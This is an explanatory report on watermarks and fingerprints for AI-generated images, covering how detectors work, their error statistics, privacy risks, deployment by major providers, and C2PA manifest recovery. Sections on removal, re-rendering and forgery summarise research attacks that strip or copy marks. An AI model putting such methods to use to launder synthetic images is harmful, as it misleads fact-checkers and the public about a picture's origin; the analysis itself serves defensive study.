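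Developers train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks a picture, the training software alters it (by cropping or recompressing it, for example), and the decoder tries to read the mark. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the decoder's errors while limiting how much the mark changes the picture. A stronger pattern survives more alteration and can hold more bits, but is easier to see.

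SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The researchers asked people to look for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without the mark. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any other system tested. Nearly uniform pictures, such as simple logos, are hard to mark invisibly, and a provider may leave them unmarked.

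SynthID-Image adds its mark after the picture is finished, but other systems build the mark into generation. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, turns random noise into a picture step by step. A provider can choose starting noise that contains a secret pattern, and a detector can then run the process backwards to estimate the noise and look for that pattern. This need not lower the quality of any single picture, although it can make the model's output less varied. It also ties the detector to one kind of model. Google wanted one system for all its present and future generators, so it added the mark afterwards.

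Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026) see more promise in marks built into generation than in marks added afterward, because developers can guarantee the quality of the output. Their argument is strongest for text, their main subject, since changing words in a finished text can change its meaning, while images have much more room for invisible changes.

A built-in mark is evidence that a particular model produced the picture, while a mark added afterwards shows only that the picture passed through the encoder, which can mark anything, including a photograph. In the flooded high street example, the AI editor could mark the whole exported file even though most of the scene came from the newspaper's camera. OpenAI accordingly tells users of its checking tool that a positive result means OpenAI's tools generated or exported the content.

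### Detection as a statistical test

A watermark decoder produces bits for any picture, marked or not, so its output will sometimes be close to a real payload by chance. Suppose an AI image service hides the same 48-bit payload in every picture it makes. Recompression may change a few bits, so the service treats a picture as its own if at least 41 of the 48 match.

On an unmarked picture, each bit should match about half the time, like a coin toss. If C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48, the chance that at least 41 match is

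(C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. The service could check 10 million unmarked pictures and expect only about three false matches.

This calculation assumes that decoded bits behave like fair coin tosses, but Gowal and colleagues cite evidence that they do not. If a bias in the decoder made each bit match a particular payload 60% of the time, the chance of 41 or more matches would be about 1 in 8,000, roughly 400 times higher than with fair coin tosses.

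Gowal and colleagues therefore measure the rate of false matches on real pictures. They run the decoder on *n* unmarked pictures and record the scores. If *m* of those pictures score at least as high as a new file, the file's *p-value* is

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1).

A small p-value means an unmarked picture would rarely score as high as the file. If four of 9,999 unmarked reference pictures score at least as high as the file, *p* is 0.0005, and a detector set to a false-positive rate of 0.1% would report a mark. The researchers calculate a second p-value from marked pictures, which lets the system decline to answer in unclear cases. With *n* reference pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a provider would need more than 3 million unmarked pictures to confirm a rate of 3 in 10 million this way.

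At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked pictures after the most severe version of each of 30 common alterations. The next best system detected 83.37%. These are Google's own results for the partner variant. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no published accuracy rates for Google's public detector, only help text describing false positives as very rare. As in the earlier AI-detector example, even a rate of 0.1% would produce many false alarms on a platform where few uploads carry a mark.

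### Naming a user takes more bits

The service in the 48-bit example needs one comparison to test whether a picture is its own. To find out which user made it, the service would have to give each user a different payload and compare the decoded bits with all of them, and every comparison is another chance of a coincidence. With a million registered users, the expected number of false matches for one unmarked picture is

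1,000,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.3.

If an unmarked picture has about a 3.1 in 10 million chance of matching any one payload, a service that gives each of its million users a payload has about a 27% chance of wrongly matching the picture to at least one of them. With a billion users, the service should expect about 310 false matches. But if a hundred companies each used one payload, the chance of wrongly tying the picture to any of them would be about 1 in 32,000.

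The service could require all 48 bits to match, which would make chance matches extremely rare even among a billion users. But it would then miss many of its own pictures. If each bit independently had a 98% chance of surviving a repost, all 48 would survive only 38% of the time.

A longer payload is a better solution. With 136 bits, the service could require 117 matches, which allows about the same share of errors as before. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the chance of a coincidence would then be around 1 in 10¹⁸, small enough for a billion users. The service could also first test whether any mark is present, as SynthID does, and read the payload only if it finds one. That would remove most false matches on unmarked pictures.

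A user's number is also harder to recover than the mark. After the harshest combinations of edits, SynthID-O's score detected 98% of marked pictures, while matching the payload bits detected about 92%, even though the testers knew which payload to look for. It may therefore still be possible to tell which company's tool made a damaged picture when the rest of the payload is unreadable.

### What the deployed marks attribute

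The watermarks now in use normally identify the tool, one of the four things an attribution can name, and often only the company that provides it. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a positive result in the Gemini app means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. For a video, Gemini also reports which parts contain the watermark. The result doesn't show whether the user generated a scene or altered a real one.

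OpenAI's checking service can give developers slightly more information. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes fields for the model and the time of generation, but either may be empty when the evidence is a watermark. It warns developers not to infer a prompt, account or individual creator from the result.

A watermark also can't identify the original, because it contains no earlier picture and no link to one. It can't identify the first publisher either, because the tool embeds the mark before anyone posts the file, and every later copy carries it. In the flood example, the copies from the account with forty followers and the account with half a million would give the same result.

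### Whether a payload could lead to a person

A provider could link a payload to a user, and 136 bits are plenty for this. Gowal and colleagues describe payloads as a way to distinguish models, business customers and users. The provider could put an account number in the mark, or a random number that can be linked to the user only through the provider's records. Windows Paint and Photos hide the second kind of number in pictures. Each is 128 bits long, so it would fit in SynthID-O's payload with eight bits left over, although a provider would normally want some spare bits for correcting errors.

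Such a link would sometimes help investigators, and it might have led to the service records missing from the "All Eyes on Rafah" dispute. But it would also expose a dissident who used an AI tool to blur faces in a protest photograph, because anyone who obtained the provider's records, through a court order or theft, could trace the picture to an account. Users can't easily check whether they face this risk, since neither Google's public detector nor OpenAI's displays the payload.

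Even if watermarks carried no user numbers, a provider could still trace a picture to an account by storing a fingerprint of every picture it generates and recording which account asked for it. Gowal and colleagues explored storing fingerprints as a complement to watermarking and found that storage costs and false matches grow with the size of the database, so a provider would have to delete old entries. Limits on how long providers keep logs and who can see them therefore matter as much for privacy as what the watermark contains.

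A separate objection is the risk of a false match, which causes some embarrassment if it identifies the wrong company but could lead to a police visit if it identifies the wrong user.

### Which companies mark their output

Google has published several totals for items marked with SynthID. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) gave 20 billion in November 2025. According to Rijo, the total passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, in May 2026. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported 180 billion items in October.

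These totals count the marks companies have added, but they don't show what share of AI-generated pictures carry one. Between May and October, companies marked more than 500 million items a day on average, while Google says people make about 1 million verification requests a day.

OpenAI announced on 19 May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it would add SynthID watermarks to images made with ChatGPT, its Codex coding tool and its developer service. It extended the watermarks to audio in July and said in October that it would add them to text in the EU. It uses them alongside its content credentials. Its earlier images have no SynthID watermark.

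Meta uses its own system, Content Seal, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, marks material from its apps. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, compared the detectors that these companies released or expanded over the summer. Google then opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in early October. The table shows what each detector covers:

| Detector | Whose marks it reads | Files it accepts |
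|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini app | Google | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's checker | ByteDance apps, including TikTok and CapCut | Images, video |

Two detectors can disagree without either malfunctioning, because they may look for different watermarks. Gemini reads only Google's SynthID marks, and OpenAI's site reads only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). An investigator who doesn't know which tool made a picture would have to try at least SynthID Detector, Meta's checker and TikTok's, and would still have covered only a handful of companies.

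Watermarking depends on the provider's cooperation, and some generators don't mark their output. Susser and colleagues note that some providers may opt out and that people can run models on their own computers. Someone planning to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, so watermarks are more likely to catch careless users than determined ones.

### The Indicator and WITNESS test

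In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose AI tools have enough users to fall under California's new law. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, image services such as Midjourney and Adobe, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno.

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector, which seems to breach the new legal duties. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images made by the company's own tool. This should be the easiest task for a watermark detector, because the same company controls both the encoder and the decoder.

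The test was fairly small, with 243 checks. If Indicator and WITNESS had divided them evenly, each of the six detectors would have checked about 40 files, and a detector that misses 7% of files has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 40. The test is therefore better evidence that the other detectors miss some files than that the winner misses none. It was also run before SynthID Detector opened to the public.

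### Why "no watermark found" proves little

A detector may find no watermark because a camera took the picture, another company's tool generated it, or the provider's own tool generated it before the provider started adding marks. The mark may also be too weak to read, which Google says can happen with very simple pictures or very small edits. Heavy editing may have damaged the mark, or someone may have removed it on purpose.

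The value of a negative result depends on how many AI-generated pictures have a readable mark in the first place. Let *q* be the share of AI-generated pictures among those an investigator checks, *c* the share of AI-generated pictures that received a mark her detector can read, and *t* the chance that it finds such a mark. Ignoring false positives, the probability that a picture is AI-generated although the detector found nothing is

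*q*(1 − *ct*) / (*q*(1 − *ct*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose that half the pictures someone checks are AI-generated, 30% of those carry a readable mark, and the detector finds 95% of such marks. If the detector finds no mark in a picture, the probability that the picture is AI-generated falls only from 50% to about 42%. Even a detector that never missed a mark would lower it only to about 41%, because most of the AI-generated pictures in this example have no mark to find.

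A negative result is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether Google's current image tool made a particular file, if the investigator has an untouched copy. But Google's help page goes too far when it says that a negative result in Gemini means Google's AI did not create or edit the file. The same page later says that a detector may miss a mark after many alterations. OpenAI and the SynthID Detector site say, more cautiously, that a negative result doesn't rule out AI generation.

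Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic material circulates than to judging individual files, and compare this use to testing wastewater for disease. A music service could estimate what share of its uploads came from a particular generator, correcting for the detector's known error rates. This is sensible for a platform but doesn't help a fact-checker with one disputed picture.

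### Why companies restrict their detectors

Someone with unlimited use of a detector can change a picture slightly, check it again, and repeat until the mark disappears. The same method can add a mark to a picture that never had one. An attacker who has the decoder can do either much faster by calculating which pixels to change. Gowal and colleagues warn that when a company releases one model, it may also help people attack related models it has kept private.

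Companies therefore let the public check files without releasing the detection software, and they limit the number of checks. SynthID Detector requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, has daily limits, bans bulk checking and keeps a signature of each uploaded file for 24 hours. OpenAI limits how fast developers can send files, although organisations can apply for higher limits, and it forbids repeated queries meant to reverse-engineer a watermark. The Gemini app allows about 10 image checks in any 24 hours.

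These limits make the companies' accuracy claims hard to test. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would have to check about 3,000 unmarked pictures without a false alarm. At Gemini's limit, that would take one person about 300 days. A newsroom can easily check one viral picture, but not its whole archive.

Gowal and colleagues hope to eventually combine watermarks with digital signatures, so that the public could verify a mark without the secret needed to create one. That would require larger payloads, because a common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, nearly four times what SynthID-O can hold.

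## What removes, replaces or forges a watermark

Google tested SynthID-O against 30 common alterations, but files in circulation go through others, and an attacker will look for whichever change works best. If a change removes the mark, the detector cannot identify the file's source. If it also adds a new mark, or copies one from another file, the detector may identify the wrong source.

### Compression, cropping and photographs of screens

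After US senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June 2026 and largely disappeared from view, a hoax picture of him spread across several platforms as screenshots. Its SynthID watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This shows that the mark can survive screenshots and reposting but not how often it does, since a hoax whose mark had failed would not have made the news in this way.

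Photographing a screen damages a watermark more than taking a screenshot does, because a screenshot copies the displayed pixels almost exactly, while a photograph adds a slight angle, reflections and the phone's own image processing. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also warns that heavy compression, filters or edits could defeat the detector. These observations come from a few trials, so they don't give a failure rate. Google advises people checking a screenshot to crop it closely around the picture, which suggests that surrounding menus and captions can interfere with detection.

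In July 2026 Meta previewed a public detector for its Content Seal watermark alongside a new image generator, Muse Image. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, reported on a Reuters test of 40 Muse Image pictures. The detector verified all 40 originals. After Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their size, the detector failed to verify 22 (55%), according to the Reuters text on GDN Online. With a sample this small, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from 40% to 69%.

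Meta's website had said that its AI image detector could identify the company's pictures even after cropping. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove the signal. Siwei Lyu, a University at Buffalo researcher who had not evaluated the tool, said the effect of such changes depends on the watermark's design (University at Buffalo, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, 2026).

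Tests of three academic watermarks support Lyu's point. *One Prompt Is Enough* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the *bit error rate*, the share of payload bits that the decoder gets wrong. A rate of 0 is a perfect reading, and random guessing would produce 0.5. Cropping away half of each picture produced rates below 0.04 for all three marks, while rotating the pictures produced rates between 0.30 and 0.41. Rotation leaves most of the picture intact, but the pattern is no longer where the decoder looks for it.

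A watermark can also cover only part of a picture. In the flooded high street example, the AI editor could mark the ambulances and leave the rest of the newspaper's photograph alone, which would help an investigator see which part was synthetic. Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, tested five watermarks used in this way on four collections of pictures. They applied 55 kinds of change, none of them tuned to a particular watermark:

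| Type of change | Examples | Effect on the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Signal distortion | Compression, blur, brightness | The strongest marks often survived, but only one, MaskWM, withstood every subtype |
| Misalignment | Cropping, rotation, flipping | Recovery fell sharply; an extra signal for realigning the picture restored some of it |
| Edit made without regard to the marked area | Blacking out a region, AI inpainting | AI edits could destroy the payload even without touching the marked area |
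| Edit to the marked area itself | Replacing or regenerating it | Decoding was no better than guessing for nearly all the marks |

The AI edits in the third row can do so much damage because the software may alter pixels outside the area the user selected. If someone used a second AI tool to remove a lamp post from the flood picture, the mark on the ambulances might disappear too.

Yao and colleagues conclude that these watermarks are too brittle for production use. Their test put three of the five at a disadvantage by confining them to one region of an image, although their developers had designed them to cover the whole image. MaskWM, the most robust, also reduced image quality the most.

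The five marks hold between 32 and 256 bits, and longer payloads tolerate more errors. A detector could still recognise a 256-bit mark with a quarter of its bits wrong, but allowing the same share of errors in a 32-bit mark would falsely match about one in 290 unmarked pictures.

### Attacks designed to remove a mark

In 2024 NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, hosted a competition to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. It had two tracks with 300 watermarked pictures each. Contestants knew the watermarking method but not its settings in one track, and knew nothing about the method in the other. The organisers set the detection threshold so that about 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm, and scored each entry on how many watermarks survived and how much the pictures had changed.

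*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won both tracks. After its attack, the detector still found 4.3% of the marks in the track without prior knowledge and 3.7% in the other. The runners-up left 6.3% and 5.0%, so other teams were nearly as successful.

Removal slightly reduced image quality. In the track where the watermarking method was known, an early version of the winning attack left 2.3% of marks detectable but visibly shifted colours and contrast. Restoring the picture's appearance cut the typical pixel error for one of the two marks from about 20 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 255, but raised the share of detectable marks to 3.7%.

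Contestants could submit entries for scoring up to five times a day on each track, an advantage that many real attackers lack. The watermarks in the track with a known method were also variants of published academic designs, not the systems that Google or Meta now use.

*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025), an attack published the following year, needed no such feedback. A mark must change a picture in certain predictable ways to survive ordinary handling, and the attack used this to disrupt marks without access to a detector or knowledge of the scheme that produced them. Across the seven schemes tested, the best detection rate after the attack was 43%. The paper also reported better image quality than earlier attacks had achieved.

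Removing a watermark makes the detector miss more files but doesn't cause more false alarms, so a positive result is still good evidence. A negative result, already weak evidence, becomes weaker. Kassis and Hengartner's conclusion that a detection rate of 43% makes a watermark useless is therefore too strong for attribution, though it is right for a platform that wants to catch every synthetic upload.

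### Re-rendering by another AI model

Both of those attacks took specialist skill. General-purpose image editors can now redraw an entire picture on request, which can damage a watermark even if the user doesn't know it exists.

An AI editor typically converts a picture into an internal representation and draws a new picture from it. To keep the scene, the representation has to retain the objects, their positions and their colours. It does not need to retain a watermark designed to be invisible, and the better the watermark is hidden, the less it matters to reproducing the scene.

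Yang and colleagues express this argument mathematically. Let *b* be the payload, *Z* the editor's internal representation and *y* the picture it returns. The editor learns about the payload only through the marked picture, so the information passes along a chain:

*b* → marked picture → *Z* → *y*.

The *mutual information* I(*b*; *y*) measures, in bits, how much someone could learn about the payload from the new picture. Information can be lost at each step of such a chain but never gained, and therefore

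I(*b*; *y*) ≤ I(*b*; *Z*).

If the representation retains almost no information about the payload, no decoder can recover the payload from the output, even if the output closely matches the original image.

A second formula converts lost information into errors. Suppose that a payload bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the new picture holds *I* bits of information about it. The probability *e* that the best possible decoder gets it wrong satisfies

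*e* ≥ *h*⁻¹(1 − *I*), where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

and *h*⁻¹ gives the value of *e* between 0 and 0.5. If *I* is 0.1, the decoder will be wrong at least 32% of the time. If *I* is zero, it can only guess.

The formulas assume that real editors discard the payload. Nobody outside the companies can inspect *Z* to check this, so Yang and colleagues tested it indirectly. They took 100 photographs, some with rich texture, some with large flat areas and some containing text, and marked them with three academic watermarks. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd use classical signal processing, and RivaGAN uses a neural network. After confirming that each payload was readable, they asked six public models from OpenAI and Google to redraw the pictures. Each model had one attempt per marked picture, with the same instruction and no feedback from the decoder, for a total of 1,800 outputs.

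The table shows the bit error rates. The last column converts the study's measure of fidelity into a typical pixel error on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Editor | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 51 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 45 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 36 |
| Nano Banana | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 24 |
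| Nano Banana Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 13 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 8 |

OpenAI's models (the GPT rows) nearly erased all three payloads but changed the pictures more. GPT Image 2 kept the scene but visibly altered exposure, texture and areas that resembled text. Google's Nano Banana 2 stayed much closer to the source and still left DwtDct almost unreadable. The DwtDct result is weaker evidence than it looks because DwtDct is fragile. Ordinary noise-reduction software also produced an error rate of 0.41, and a contrast change produced 0.46.

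RivaGAN is a better test because it survived noise reduction with an error rate of 0.02. It did badly with OpenAI's models and fairly well with Google's. If errors were independent, the service in the earlier example, which requires 41 matches out of 48 bits, would still recognise about three-quarters of its pictures at an error rate of 0.12 but almost none at 0.40. The published rates are averages, however, and an average of 0.12 could also mean that most pictures kept the whole payload while a minority lost all of it.

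Newer editors destroyed less of the watermarks. Averaged over the three marks, the error rate fell from 0.48 to 0.41 across OpenAI's three versions and from 0.33 to 0.27 across Google's. Models that reproduce the source more faithfully apparently also reproduce more of the mark. If this continues, an attacker who uses a better editor will get a more convincing copy with more of its watermark intact. But two companies with three versions each are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals.

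The study did not test SynthID or any mark built into the generation process. SynthID's developers trained it to withstand many alterations, so it might do better than RivaGAN. The high error rates do not show that the information was gone, because a fixed decoder can also fail when a model shifts or reshapes the scene slightly. A decoder that corrected for such shifts might be able to read some of these payloads.

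Rewording the instruction changed DwtDct's error rates by less than 0.01 in the two models tested, so companies can't solve the problem by blocking requests that mention watermarks. An innocent request to restore an old photograph may have the same effect.

Image quality may also mislead an investigator comparing two copies, because the cleaner copy may be the laundered one. GPT Image 2 brightened dark areas and sharpened blurred ones, so its outputs scored better than other altered versions of the source images on measures of how natural a picture looks.

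Re-rendering can replace a mark as well as remove it. OpenAI and Google both now add SynthID marks to their output. Yang and colleagues also found traces of content credentials in all 100 outputs they sampled from each company, although they did not verify the signatures. If the tool that added the ambulances to the flood picture had left its own company's watermark, and someone then redrew the picture with Google's editor, SynthID Detector could correctly report that Google's AI had created or edited the file, while the earlier mark was no longer readable. An investigator could then wrongly attribute the ambulances to Google's editor. Yang and colleagues recommend that editors preserve or link to any earlier provenance claims, which would prevent this error if the earlier claim were still readable when the file reached the editor.

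### Whether any watermark can be unremovable

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that the weakness is general. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if certain conditions hold, even when the attacker doesn't know the secret key or the type of watermark. The argument has four premises:

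1. **The attacker can judge quality.** She can tell whether a changed output is still good, perhaps by asking another AI model.
2. **She can make small changes that often preserve quality**, such as rewriting a phrase or regenerating a patch of a picture. She discards the changes that don't.
3. **Enough such changes erase the influence of the starting point.** After many rounds, the result is close to a random draw from all the good outputs that she could have reached.
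4. **The detector rarely flags unmarked outputs.** Otherwise its positive results would mean little.

The conclusion follows in one step. A random draw from the good outputs has nothing to do with the secret key, so the detector should flag it no more often than its false-positive rate, *α*. If the attacker's result differs from a true random draw by at most *δ* (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then

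P(the detector flags the result) ≤ *α* + *δ*.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a *δ* of 1%, the detector would flag at most 1.1% of the attacker's outputs. The attack removed all three text watermarks the researchers tested, with only minor loss of quality.

Better AI models make the first two premises easier to satisfy. Premise 3 is the most doubtful for pictures. A student who wants an unmarked essay will accept any good essay on the subject, so she can move far from the original, but someone spreading a fake photograph of a particular politician needs to keep that face and scene. If every acceptable result has to resemble the starting picture, the result always depends on that picture, and a mark in its overall layout might survive. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mark that is inseparable from what the picture shows. But a provider can't put such a mark into a photograph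 that a user has asked it to retouch, and invisible marks like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment are separable by design.

Slowness is a weaker objection to watermark attacks than it was in 2023. Repeating small changes over many rounds takes time, which would matter to someone processing a million pictures but much less to someone spreading one fake. The editors in Yang and colleagues' study damaged watermarks in a single request.

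Watermarks can still be worth having if most people don't try to remove them. If 10% of the people who share AI-generated pictures attempt removal and 95% of them succeed, a detector would still find about 90% of the marks it would otherwise have found. That would work well for a platform labelling everyday synthetic content. It would be much less useful to a fact-checker, who is likely to see a larger share of pictures from people who attempt removal.

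### Forged marks and mistaken ones

A forged mark ties a file to a tool that did not make it. Its most damaging use is probably on a genuine photograph, since a politician caught on camera could cite a positive result from an official detector to call the picture fake. A trivial AI edit to the photograph could have the same effect without forgery, as in the attack on credentials described earlier.

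Copying a mark is harder, but researchers have done it. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues attacked two academic designs that build the mark into an image generator's starting noise. Using one marked picture and an unrelated model, they imprinted the mark on real images. This weakens the main advantage of built-in marks for attribution, which is that their presence should mean a particular model generated the picture. Shamshad and colleagues cite other studies in which attackers removed or imitated marks, sometimes with very simple techniques.

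Google's researchers hope to eventually put a digital signature in the payload. This would stop an attacker from inventing a new payload but not from copying an existing one into another picture, where the signature would still verify unless it also covered some description of the content. That description would have to stay the same after compression and cropping yet differ between pictures, and the more changes it tolerates, the easier forgery becomes.

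The best-known claim to have forged a deployed watermark came in April 2026, when a software developer said they had reverse-engineered SynthID and shown how to strip its marks from generated pictures or insert them into other works. Google said this was untrue. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge, Weatherbed answered "Kind of, but not really." Enough damage will remove any mark, so a successful removal is little evidence that the developer understood the system. Insertion would be stronger evidence, because Google's own detector would have to accept a mark on a picture that Google's tools had never handled. Independent testers could settle whether insertion works by starting with photographs whose camera files they already held.

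False matches can also occur without a forger. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini appeared to repeat its result for the first file in a chat for later files. A user who checked a watermarked picture and then a genuine one could have received a positive result for both. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Any informal test of SynthID through Gemini before that date may be affected, unless the tester started a new chat for each file.

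A case in October is harder to explain. Two weeks after Google opened its dedicated detector to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector.

The update suggests that at least some of the results were wrong, but the denials alone would not have shown it, because a colleague may have retouched a picture before the politician received it, or a phone may have applied an AI edit its owner did not notice. An investigator with a disputed result should ask for the original camera file and check it with the same detector. If the detector finds a mark in the posted copy but not in the camera file, someone probably used an AI tool in between. If both test positive and nobody used AI, the detector is probably wrong.

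## Recovering a lost credential from the content itself

A watermark's payload can be a reference number for a stored copy of the picture's manifest, which software can use to fetch that copy after a platform has stripped the attached one. Software can also find the stored copy using a fingerprint, which it can recompute from the stripped file. C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint used in this way a **soft binding**.

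### How the look-up works

The signer has to prepare in advance by storing the manifest in an online registry, together with the watermark's number or the picture's fingerprint. When a copy later turns up without its manifest, the checking software works through five steps:

1. **Read the content.** The software decodes the watermark payload or computes the fingerprint.
2. **Search the registry.** A payload either is in the registry or is not. With a fingerprint, the software finds the closest stored code and accepts it if the difference is small enough.
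3. **Fetch the manifest** stored under that entry.
4. **Validate the manifest** by checking its signature and certificate, as with an attached one.
5. **Check the hard binding** by comparing the file's hash with the one in the manifest.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working example: a developer reads the number from TrustMark, an openly licensed watermark, and uses it to retrieve the matching manifests. But C2PA's list of approved methods held 53 entries in September 2026, 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. A stripped file doesn't indicate which one the signer used, so a thorough checker has to try many of them.

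If the hash matches, the file is the one the signer signed, apart from any data in the exclusion range, and it can be attributed as well as if the manifest had never been lost. The hash matches only if whoever removed the manifest left the rest of the file unchanged, and social media platforms that recompress uploads change it.

If the hash doesn't match, the software has found a manifest that probably describes an earlier version of the picture. Suppose the AI editor in the flooded high street example had watermarked the picture and stored its manifest. The copy from the large account would lead to that manifest, which would name the editor and list the newspaper's photograph as an ingredient. The investigator would have good leads to the tool and the original, but none to the first publisher. The hash wouldn't match because the platform had recompressed the picture, but it also wouldn't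 match if someone had added a capsized bus or copied the watermark from a different picture, so the mismatch alone couldn't show which had happened.

A fingerprint stored in the manifest can help rule out a copied watermark. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes the test. The fingerprint is a list of numbers, and the software accepts the manifest if the distance between the stored list *f* and the list *g* computed from the file is within a limit *R*:

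‖*g* − *f*‖ ≤ *R*.

The developers train this fingerprint to stay nearly the same under ordinary handling but to change when the content changes. It can still miss a small edit that alters what a picture means, so the investigator should also compare the file with the manifest's thumbnail, if there is one.

### Sixty combinations and two routes

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could learn if a provider used every method at once. They assume that a secure cloud service generates, watermarks and signs each file, and stores its manifest and fingerprint in linked databases. They list the results a checker could get from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint after attacks, errors and ordinary handling.

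Researchers found that only 20 of 60 possible combinations justify high confidence that the file is the one the provider signed and that nobody has changed its record. In all 20, either the attached manifest validates and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

The attached manifest accounts for 16 of the 20 successful combinations. In the 44 combinations besides those 16, the manifest is missing or does not match, and the watermark recovers the right one in only four. In two of those four, the file had the wrong manifest attached, perhaps because an attacker swapped it. These counts don't show how often each combination occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until credentials become more common.

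They conclude that fingerprints cannot deliver high confidence but are valuable to people investigating high-risk cases by hand. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and one search may return several matches, so a person has to review them. That review may require storing thumbnails as well as fingerprints, which costs much more.

The study may be too strict about eight combinations in which the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file. It rates these results as low or lowest confidence and recommends human review for several of them, but a cryptographic match should be equally strong evidence however the software found the manifest. Counting these eight would raise the total from 20 to 28. Fingerprints would still be weak evidence for files that have changed since signing, which are far more common.

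### How often a look-up finds the right entry

The best measurements come from an October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops provenance software. They built a registry of 98,985 images from a public collection of Amazon product photographs, altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways, including compression, cropping, rotation and pasting into a screenshot, and tested 21 image fingerprints on the results. They set each fingerprint's acceptance threshold so that an unregistered picture would wrongly match a registry entry in about one in 10 million comparisons.

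The best fingerprint, the winner of a copy-detection contest, found the right entry for 75.5% of the altered copies. Its developers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use, which rules it out for many services. The best permissively licensed fingerprint, a version of the general image model DINOv2, found 65.0%. PDQ, a simpler code from Meta, found 49.5%. The ISCC Image-Code, part of the only open standard on C2PA's list that covers several media, found 42.7%.

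These averages depend on the mix of alterations. Every method coped well with compression and resizing, but the simpler codes failed on cropping. When the researchers cropped images to the central 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 did so 91% of the time. Pictures pasted into a screenshot layout were hardest, and even the best method ranked the right original first for only 18% of them. It therefore makes sense to crop a screenshot to the picture before looking it up.

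Watermark look-ups have a different weakness: they can find a mark in an unmarked image, as the benchmark showed with TrustMark. TrustMark adds spare bits so that its decoder can repair a damaged payload, which means the decoder sometimes "repairs" the random bits from an unmarked image into a valid payload. The researchers checked 85 unmarked images, each in four forms such as compressed or cropped. Depending on the version of TrustMark, the detector reported a mark in at least one form of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images.

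These false alarms matter most if a tool reports a watermark without looking up the number it contains. TrustMark's payload has 61 bits in the setting tested, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values. If false payloads were random, the chance of one matching any of a million registered numbers would be less than one in a trillion.

### Using both signals

The researchers also watermarked their registered files and applied the same kinds of alteration, to test whether fingerprinting could identify copies that watermarking had missed. The table shows the share of altered copies for which each method succeeded.

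| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% (TrustMark) | 61% (DINOv2, small version) | 69% |
| Audio | 24% (AudioSeal) | 67% (Chromaprint) | 71% |
| Video | 92% (Video Seal) | 62% (ISCC Video-Code) | 92% |

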